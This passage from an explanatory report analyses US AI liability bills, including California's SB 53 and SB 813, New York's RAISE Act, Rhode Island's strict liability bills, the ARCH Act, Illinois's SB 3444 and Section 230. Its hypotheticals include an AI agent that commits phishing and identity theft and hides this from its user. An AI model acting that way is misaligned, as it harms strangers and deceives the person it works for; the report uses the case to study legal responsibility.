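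Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train, and up to $100 million if training had cost $1 billion. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The two bills also penalize different conduct. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and prohibited them from releasing models with unreasonable risks. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish required documents or report an incident, making false statements, or breaking its own safety plan. If a developer honestly published a weak plan and followed it, the state might have no case under SB 53 even after a disaster. Victims could still sue for negligence and cite the plan as evidence.

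California changed the rules for those lawsuits more directly with AB 316, a 2025 law that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety. Neither had sponsored SB 1047, and AB 316 has no known connection to Open Philanthropy's grants. The law removes one defense, but plaintiffs must still prove their case.

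### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to reduce the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

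The RAISE Act does not let injured people sue for violations. If a developer failed to report a dangerous incident and a similar incident later killed someone, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, but the victim's family would have to rely on ordinary tort law. The penalty would go to the state, and even the maximum of $3 million would be less than a third of the loss if a life is valued at $10 million.

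Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier* compares it with the California and New York laws. Unlike SB 1047, bills such as California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444 would give developers protection from lawsuits.

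## Strict liability bills in Rhode Island and New York, and a 2026 model bill

In 2025, legislators in Rhode Island and New York introduced bills that would make developers liable for certain injuries however careful they had been, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Weil's work on the bills in both states is the clearest documented case of a scholar in Open Philanthropy's network shaping AI liability legislation, though no known grant paid specifically for that work.

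### The Rhode Island bill, clause by clause

Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu introduced its companion, S 358, the next month. The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), is about two pages long and uses definitions much like those in SB 1047. It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and retrained versions of them if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

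The bill also covers "derivatives," such as unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies retrained for $1 million or less. A copy retrained for $5 million seems to fit neither definition, perhaps because of a drafting mistake.

A developer would be strictly liable for an injury if:

1. the victim was not a user of the model and suffered the kind of harm that an ordinary negligence claim requires,
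2. the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it, and
3. neither the user nor any intermediary intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

An intermediary is someone who retrained the model, built software around it or otherwise modified it. The bill excludes defamation.

This is narrower than strict liability for blasting because it applies only when the model does something the law would not allow a person to do. The closest existing rule makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised those employees carefully. Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, made this comparison in supporting a later version of the bill, arguing that replacing an employee with an AI system should not leave the victim with nobody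 to sue.

Many torts and crimes, including fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. H 5224 requires courts to presume that a model had the necessary mental state if a person who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can try to disprove this, perhaps with records showing that the model took a false price from an outdated list rather than inventing it, but cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

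The developer also has two defenses. It escapes strict liability if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. It also escapes if the injury came from a "capabilities failure," in which the model did worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime for a human. The capabilities defense seems to add little, since the victim must already show that the model did something that would be a tort or crime for a human.

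### Three cases

Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. These acts would be crimes if a person committed them, and the user could not have prevented or detected them with reasonable care. The developer would therefore have to pay. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one.

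The wording leaves some doubt even here, because many of the victims would have lost only money, and no sentence in the bill settles whether such losses count. Negligence law seldom covers them, so the developer could argue that stolen savings are not the kind of harm the bill requires. The victims could reply that the limit in negligence law concerns whom a defendant has a duty to protect, and that a theft is plainly an actual harm.

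**A user directs an attack.** In the hospital cyberattack that kills 300 people, the criminal intended the harm, so the bill would give the families no new rights. They would still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the system misses a tumor. If a competent radiologist would also have missed it, the developer would owe nothing. If a competent radiologist would have found it, the miss would count as negligence, and the developer would have to pay even if it had tested the system thoroughly. But the developer would not be strictly liable if the hospital already knew that the system tended to miss such tumors, because the hospital could then have anticipated the error.

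The anticipation requirement could weaken the bill over time. Once everyone knows that AI agents occasionally commit fraud, a developer can argue that any user could have anticipated it. A user who supervised the agent carefully would not be negligent, so the victims might again have no one to sue.

### Weil's part in the bill

The House Judiciary Committee heard H 5224 on February 11, 2025. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, strongly supported it. He argued that a user who could not have foreseen an AI system's misconduct should not be liable, but that current law would often spare the developer from liability too. He thought product liability would not solve this problem because it applies only to commercial sellers of products, so it would not cover models that companies give away or provide as a service. Even where it applies, he argued,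 it usually works much like negligence.

The sponsors' press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), quotes Weil calling the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly." In June 2025, Weil wrote that he had helped design S 358. A few weeks later, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he described his work with Gu and with New York Assembly member Alex Bores.

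Weil said in the interview that he and the legislators had chosen to leave out misuse. He thinks developers should sometimes be liable for it, and that negligence may be too weak a standard. But he said the public debate over SB 1047's liability terms had focused almost entirely on misuse, where it is easy to ask why a knife maker should pay for a stabbing. He expected it to be much easier to defend holding developers liable for harm their users never intended.

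The limit to non-users follows from his view that customers have some power over developers because they can switch to a competitor. A stranger whose identity the agent stole has no such influence.

The bill also leaves out punitive damages and compulsory insurance, which Weil proposed for harm too large for a developer to pay for, so it would not solve this judgment-proof problem. It would still encourage developers to prevent accidents they could afford to compensate, and some of those precautions might also prevent larger disasters.

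### Opposition in 2025

TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, opposed the bill. Its *HB 5224* (2025) called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and objected that the bill treated large models as inherently dangerous regardless of how they are used. It also warned that companies would stop releasing large models openly because they could not account for every later misuse.

The misuse objection does not account for the bill's exclusion of conduct that a user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated. TechNet had a stronger argument about innocent changes. If another company spent $500,000 retraining an open model and unforeseeably made it dangerous, the original developer would have to pay for the resulting injuries.

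TechNet also pointed out that the bill never defines "user." If a hospital offers a chatbot to its patients, the user might be the hospital, the patient or both. The bill protects only non-users, so an injured patient could recover damages under it only if the patient did not count as a user.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.5224, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) argued that businesses that deploy AI are often best placed to manage its risks, since the developer may have little idea how they use it. This is a good reason to hold a business responsible when it uses a model for an unsuitable purpose, but it is less persuasive in the fraud case, where the deployer could not have anticipated the model's behavior either. The coalition also compared the bill to SB 1047 and quoted Newsom's veto message, although H 5224 would not have required safety plans, audits or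 any other action before an injury.

Neither bill left committee. On the day of the hearing, the House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). The Senate bill had the same outcome on March 18, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from June 20. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that the technology industry had resisted less than the sponsors expected, and that the bills had stalled for the same reasons as most legislation.

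### New York's version

Bores introduced A 8833, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act*, in the New York State Assembly on June 9, 2025. Its liability rule, defenses and presumption about mental states match those of H 5224 nearly word for word, and it would give the same results in the three cases above.

A 8833 differs from Rhode Island's bill mainly in dropping retrained models and derivatives from its definitions. If a small company retrained a frontier model and the new version committed fraud, the original developer could argue that the retrained version was not a "covered model." The victim could respond that the bill expressly discusses intermediaries that retrain a model, which would make little sense if retraining ended the developer's responsibility. Rhode Island's wording avoids most of this dispute.

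The Assembly referred A 8833 to its Committee on Science and Technology in 2025 and again on January 7, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The bill has one sponsor and no recorded action since then. Unless it passes, it will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends.

### Rhode Island tries again

Carson and three colleagues introduced a new bill, H 8052, in February 2026, and Weil has no known role in it. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026) keeps the basic principle but makes several large changes.

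| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models above thresholds for computing power and cost, and their derivatives | Any AI system |
| Who can recover | Non-users | Anyone injured |
| When the user's role rules out the developer's strict liability | The user intended the conduct or could have anticipated it | The user intended the conduct or negligently caused it |
| Effect of the two defenses | Block strict liability | Block all liability, including for negligence |

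Under the change to the user's role, a person who knew that agents sometimes commit fraud but supervised one properly would not be negligent, so the developer would still have to pay.

The stronger defenses could leave some victims worse off than under current law. Suppose a self-driving car company ignores a nearly free software fix, and one of its cars then kills a pedestrian whom a careful human driver would also have hit. Today the family could argue that skipping the fix was negligent, but H 8052 would give the company a complete defense. The defenses also refer to a "covered model," a term the 2026 bill no longer defines, so a court would have to decide which systems the defenses apply to.

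TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026) made a more detailed case against this version, objecting that "developer" now included anyone who retrained a model. That is a serious problem for small companies, since a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an existing model could face the same strict liability as the company that built it.

TechNet's claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety is much weaker. A developer that must pay for injuries saves money by preventing any injury that costs less to prevent than to compensate. TechNet also argued that tracing an injury to a specific development decision is exceptionally hard, but the bill would require victims to trace it only to what the AI system did. Negligence, the rule TechNet prefers, would require them to connect the injury to a mistake by the developer.

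TechNet called the presumption about mental states an unworkable fiction, because AI systems produce output from statistical patterns and do not have intentions. But the presumption lets a court apply torts such as fraud by looking at conduct, without having to believe that the system has intentions. Juries usually infer what a human defendant was thinking from conduct too. TechNet's objection to the human standard of care is harder to answer. Courts know what to expect of a driver or a radiologist, but there may be no human equivalent for an AI system that makes thousands of adjustments a second to a power grid.

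The committee held H 8052 for further study on March 26 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). The bill had no Senate companion. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed that session. Rhode Island did pass three laws on particular uses of AI: one regulates companion chatbots, one restricts the use of AI in mental health treatment, and one requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is documenting their visit.

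### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill with a blank space for the name of the state. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous. If enacted, it would settle by statute a question that Weil has asked courts to decide.

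Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their models caused, meaning:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The first three can result from a single event or add up over 12 months. The Act has no exception for misuse and no defense based on how a human would have performed, so it gives very different results from the Rhode Island bill in the three cases.

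| Case | H 5224 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent commits fraud for an innocent user | Developer pays, if the victims' losses count as actual harm | No strict liability unless the total harm reaches a threshold |
| A criminal uses a model to attack hospitals and 300 patients die | No new liability | Developer pays |
| A model misses a tumor that a competent radiologist would also miss | No new liability | No strict liability unless such errors cause at least 100 deaths in 12 months |

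The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims of a disaster cannot be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside a few companies' laboratories. The ARCH Act would remove that burden for the hospital families. But families of victims in a smaller disaster, such as an attack that killed 90 people and reached none of the other thresholds, would have to rely on existing law.

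Counting harm over 12 months could also extend the rule well beyond disasters. A model that gives medical advice to hundreds of millions of people might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year while saving thousands of lives. Its developer would be strictly liable for the deaths and receive no credit for the lives saved. Yet a single family might struggle to use the rule, because it would have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths.

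Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model. Suppose one developer releases a model's weights, another improves the model, and a terrorist uses the improved version to cause $6 billion of harm. A court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the first developer and 70% to the second. If the second can pay only $1 billion, the victims can collect the other $5 billion from the first, although its share is $1.8 billion. The Act would exempt cloud providers, universities, and businesses that merely use or adapt a model.

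The Act makes a developer that releases model weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years, including those caused by models others derive from the weights. It does not clearly explain how this clause fits with the general rule, which has no five-year limit and does not mention foreseeability. If courts read the clause as a limit, releasing a model openly could eventually carry less liability than keeping it private. That would be odd, since the developer still cannot take the weights back after five years.

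The ARCH Act has no punitive damages clause and does not require insurance. Its findings describe harm on a scale that no victim or downstream business could absorb or insure against, but the Act does not ensure that the developer could pay either. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties, capped at $5 million per violation unless the harm involved critical infrastructure. The strict liability rule applies only after a catastrophe, so it would add no liability for a near miss.

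The Act also has no documented connection to Weil. Both he and the institute compare frontier AI to blasting, but the comparison is obvious to anyone who knows American tort law. The institute's best-known donors differ from Open Philanthropy's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Elon Musk provided seed money for its first AI safety grants soon after its founding in 2014. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a major gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute says it does not accept money from Big Tech.

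### The companion bill on product liability

The Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which is not limited to catastrophic harms. It would classify frontier models as products even when companies provide them as an online service, and would treat their developers as the manufacturers. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that developers exploit uncertainty about whether an AI model is a product, and gives a child's suicide as one example of the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

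Victims would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider whether people could realistically supervise and stop the model, whether the developer had reasonable safeguards, and how well it had tested the model before release. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine retraining would not count as a substantial alteration, and neither would changes the developer should have known its release would enable.

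Unlike the ARCH Act, this bill would let victims sue the businesses that distribute or deploy a defective model, if their conduct was also a proximate cause of the harm. It also lacks a punitive damages clause and an insurance requirement. Under negligence law, a company may avoid testing its model for fear of creating evidence against itself. The bill addresses this weakness by requiring developers to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

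## Bills that would shield developers from liability

Other legislators have proposed safe harbors, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they take certain safety or disclosure steps. California's SB 813, Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act took this approach. Only SB 813 has become law, apparently without the safe harbor.

### SB 813: immunity for certified systems

The March 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organizations certify AI models and applications. California's attorney general would have chosen these organizations after reviewing their staff, their independence from the AI industry and their plans for checking developers. The plans had to cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that the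 system was certified at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of this version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes a hypothetical company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would owe no damages, even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw its approval.

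The attorney general could have dismissed a certifier for approving a system that caused significant harm, but could not have changed a certifier's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal for private governance, though he wrote that the views were his own. His paper cites remarks from March 2025, the same month as this version of SB 813, so the two were probably written at about the same time. The bill has no known connection to Open Philanthropy's grants.

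Ball's proposal is narrower than the bill because it covers only misuse, so victims could still sue if a model caused harm that no user wanted. It also leaves out self-driving cars and drones, which Ball thinks existing law can handle reasonably well. The families in the two examples would therefore keep their claims. Oversight would apply to whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one model could soon be out of date.

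Technology lobbies opposed SB 813 even though it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet preferred to rely on established standards bodies. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards without holding back innovation.

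At the committee's April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome this presumption by introducing evidence against it. Since a plaintiff suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway, the change removed most of the bill's protection. The presumption also applied only to developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the car company as usual.

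The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped the bill that May, according to Plural Policy. It returned in January 2026 as a plan for a state commission on AI standards and "independent verification organizations," according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records final votes on August 30 of 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed it in September, together with a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

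The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law creates a voluntary system for independent assessments, and the office does not list protection from lawsuits among the things the law does. A developer could still offer a favorable assessment as evidence of reasonable care.

### SB 3444: no liability for the largest disasters

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms," defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

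To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. The protection would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

These conditions are easy to meet. The plan must describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but nobody has to judge whether they are adequate. The bill also does not require the developer to follow the plan after release, so a developer that promised to monitor its users and then stopped could apparently keep its protection. A developer could also comply by following another state's "substantially similar" rules, so one that obeyed California's SB 53, which gives no immunity, might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more.

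The size threshold would produce strange results. Suppose a careless developer's model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. At $10 million per life, the developer could owe about $990 million if the weapon killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, but would owe nothing if it killed 100. The ARCH Act uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable for the largest disasters.

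SB 3444 might not shield a developer from liability for a hospital cyberattack that kills 300 people if a criminal directed the attack. The developer could argue that the bill still applies because the model wrote the malware without human help, and doing so amounted to aiding a crime. The bill would clearly protect the developer if an AI agent planned and carried out the attack by itself.

OpenAI testified for the bill. A spokesperson told *Wired* in April 2026 that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card," according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable for certain harms to children.

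Two legal scholars also criticized SB 3444 in Munis's article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that intentional harm involving AI would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers almost complete protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." Weil and LawAI have both received Open Philanthropy money, so people in its network publicly opposed a leading AI company on this bill.

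In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer as saying that the company had backed the bill because it would contribute to national safety standards, and that the company had been "silent" on liability. Her account is hard to accept in full, since the liability protection was the bill's main incentive and Cunningham had called it "an initiative of OpenAI."

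Both companies then endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that requires outside safety audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). SB 3444 never received a recorded vote. It missed its last committee deadline on May 22 and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

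### The RISE Act: tools for licensed professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The protection would override state tort law.

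The developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limits. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any written principles used in training. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. Professionals would receive a separate guide to the product's known weaknesses.

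Lummis argues in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that different state rules discourage investment. Under her bill, professionals would remain responsible for checking the AI's work. This makes sense when a doctor can compare an AI's advice with a patient's test results, but less sense when the AI is useful because it finds things the professional cannot check.

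The Act's definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm. The Act would therefore protect some negligent developers, but not reckless ones. A developer would have 30 days after discovering a serious new flaw to update its documents. If it found the flaw on June 1 and someone died because of the flaw on June 20, the developer would keep its immunity unless it had been reckless.

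People who never used an AI product would lose claims too. Suppose an engineer uses one to check a dam for a city, the product misses a crack, and the dam collapses, killing 300 people downstream. Their families could not sue the developer for negligence. They would have a negligence claim against the engineer only if the engineer had failed to use the product with reasonable care. Even then, an engineer with only $5 million in insurance and assets could pay less than 0.2% of a $3 billion loss.

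AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025).

### One disaster under three bills

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon that kills 300 people, none of whom had used the model. The developer had published a safety plan and followed it until release, but then failed to notice a common trick for getting around its safeguards, one that most of its rivals had blocked. Under current law, the families would have a good argument that the developer was negligent.

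| | SB 813 (March 2025 version) | SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Have a private organization certify the system | Publish a safety plan, follow it until release, and publish test results | Publish a model card, the model's instructions and a guide to its weaknesses |
| Harms covered | Personal injury and property damage of any size | Disasters above the threshold that involve certain weapons or autonomous crimes | Errors in tools that licensed professionals use for clients |
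| Who loses the right to sue | Anyone injured, whether the defendant is the developer, a deployer or a user | Victims of those disasters, but only against the developer | Clients and strangers, but only against the developer |
| What ends the protection | Intentional misconduct, or loss of certification before the injury | Intentional or reckless conduct, or an overlapping federal law | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |
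| The biological attack | The families lose if the model was certified | The families must prove recklessness | The families can sue as they can now |

The families would have fared much better under the amended SB 813. They could have overcome the presumption that the developer had been careful by showing that it failed to block the trick.

### What developers and victims would gain or lose

The best argument for a safe harbor is that a developer cannot know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. It has less reason to spend more on safety if doing so may not protect it in court. A safe harbor protects a developer that meets a known standard, and a certifier can check whether the developer meets it before anyone gets hurt.

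Ramakrishnan's example shows how this could help. A developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose a basic safety program for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. Suppose courts would always find the basic program negligent, the advanced one negligent half the time, and the comprehensive one never negligent.

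Including expected damages, the basic program would cost the developer $60 million and the advanced program would cost $62.5 million, so the developer would choose the basic program. If the advanced program guaranteed immunity, its total cost would fall to $50 million, and the developer would choose it instead.

The same safe harbor would have the opposite effect on a developer with $200 billion in assets. Without the safe harbor, the advanced program would cost this developer $550 million, including $500 million in expected damages, so it would choose the comprehensive program.

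| Developer's assets | Choice without the safe harbor | Choice with it | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic program | Advanced program | Falls from $2 billion to $1 billion |
| $200 billion | Comprehensive program | Advanced program | Rises from $200 million to $1 billion |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same objection without numbers, warning that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the minimum. The result also depends on who sets the standard. If competing certifiers accepted the basic program, both developers would choose it, and the expected harm from each would be $2 billion.

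The argument from certainty therefore supports SB 813 better than the other two bills, because only SB 813 required someone to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. But the certifier would need to know which precautions work. Weil doubts that regulators know this for the most advanced systems, and private certifiers might not know more than regulators do.

Even if a safe harbor made disasters less likely, people who were still injured would have to bear the loss. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what the nuclear industry owes, but it guarantees more than $16 billion for the victims of an accident. None of the three bills would require developers to buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund.

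The Consumer Attorneys of California proposed rewarding good practice more simply, by letting a developer cite its compliance with a certifier's standards as evidence of due care. Courts can already consider such evidence. It would help the developer if the standards were strong, and the victim could explain any weaknesses in them. But this approach would not give developers the certainty they want.

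LawAI has suggested that if Congress made developers strictly liable for the theft of their model weights, it could also let them apply for a safe harbor. Victims would give up less this way than under SB 3444, provided they could still sue a protected developer for negligence.

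## Federal bills on AI liability and Section 230

SB 3444 and the RISE Act would give AI developers new protection from lawsuits. Developers might already have some protection under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed removing that protection for AI and making developers easier to sue. Congress has also considered replacing state AI laws with federal ones, which could also affect ordinary tort claims.

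### Does Section 230 cover what an AI model writes?

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another." If someone posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but not the network.

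A service loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a roommate-matching site was not immune for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, though it was immune for what they wrote in an open comments box.

An AI model generates its own answers, so its developer seems more like an author than a message board operator does. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the law. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover such content.

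The opposing argument is that a model responds to a user's request by drawing on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it displays excerpts from websites. The argument is most persuasive when a model repeats a passage it has found. If a model copied a website's instructions for making a toxin, the developer could argue that the website supplied the information, but that would be much harder to argue if the model had worked out a missing step.

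Section 230 matters less when an AI agent causes harm through its actions. If an agent breaks into a company's database, the company's claim is about the break-in, not about anything the developer published. Section 230 also does not always bar claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast.

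### The attempts to remove the immunity

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. The bill would have denied online services Section 230 immunity against any lawsuit or criminal charge based on conduct that involved their use or provision of generative AI. It created no new liability, so a plaintiff would still have had to prove negligence, a product defect or some other existing claim.

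The word "involved" made the bill broad. If a social network offered an AI tool that corrects spelling and a user ran a defamatory post through it, the network could have lost its immunity for a statement that was entirely the user's idea. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only for the words that the AI generated.

Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2025, a bipartisan group led by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham went further, introducing a bill that would repeal Section 230 for every online service two years after enactment. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn also includes repeal, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

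### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims in federal court. This would settle whether software is a product, a question state courts have left open. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors were responding mainly to the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots.

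Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), which covers product liability litigation, lists four routes to liability:

1. **Negligent design:** the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. **Negligent failure to warn:** the developer did not give adequate warning of a foreseeable risk.
3. **Breach of express warranty:** the system did not do what the developer had promised.
4. **Strict liability:** the system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous.

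The fourth route is narrower than Weil's strict liability because a victim would have to prove that the system was defective, though not that anyone was careless. Under Weil's rule for abnormally dangerous activities, the victim would only have to prove that the activity caused the harm.

Even so, the bill would make some defects easier to prove. A plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make a model safe. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the plaintiff could instead argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable," a term the bill does not define. A jury could also infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. If an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account while booking a flight, for example,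 the stranger might not have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

In 2026, Ramakrishnan proposed a similar inference for AI malfunctions. The similarity is not evidence that either the bill or the proposal influenced the other, because the bill came first and courts have long allowed such inferences for ordinary products, such as a new car whose brakes suddenly fail.

The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue. Businesses that deploy AI could be liable too, but only in certain circumstances, such as when they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

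The table of contents in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also lists a title on "unconscionable liability limitations." It would stop AI companies from using contracts to make others waive their rights or to limit liability unreasonably. This would help a hospital that had to accept a developer's standard terms to use a model. It would make less difference to the patients killed in the hospital cyberattack, who had waived nothing because they had no contract with the developer.

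Another title would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. Victims would then have someone to serve with a lawsuit, though they might still be unable to collect damages from a company abroad, as Weil has warned.

The Drug & Device Law Blog criticized the bill's findings for echoing allegations from chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet held a company liable. That criticism of the findings is fair, but it is a weaker argument against the bill itself, since each plaintiff would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

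### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Duty of care is a negligence concept, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution would normally not be liable. The law firm still sees the draft as moving AI regulation toward product liability.

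Repealing Section 230 would affect far more companies than the duty of care would. Social networks, review sites and online marketplaces would lose their protection from liability for what users post. The draft would therefore have many more potential opponents than a bill about AI liability alone.

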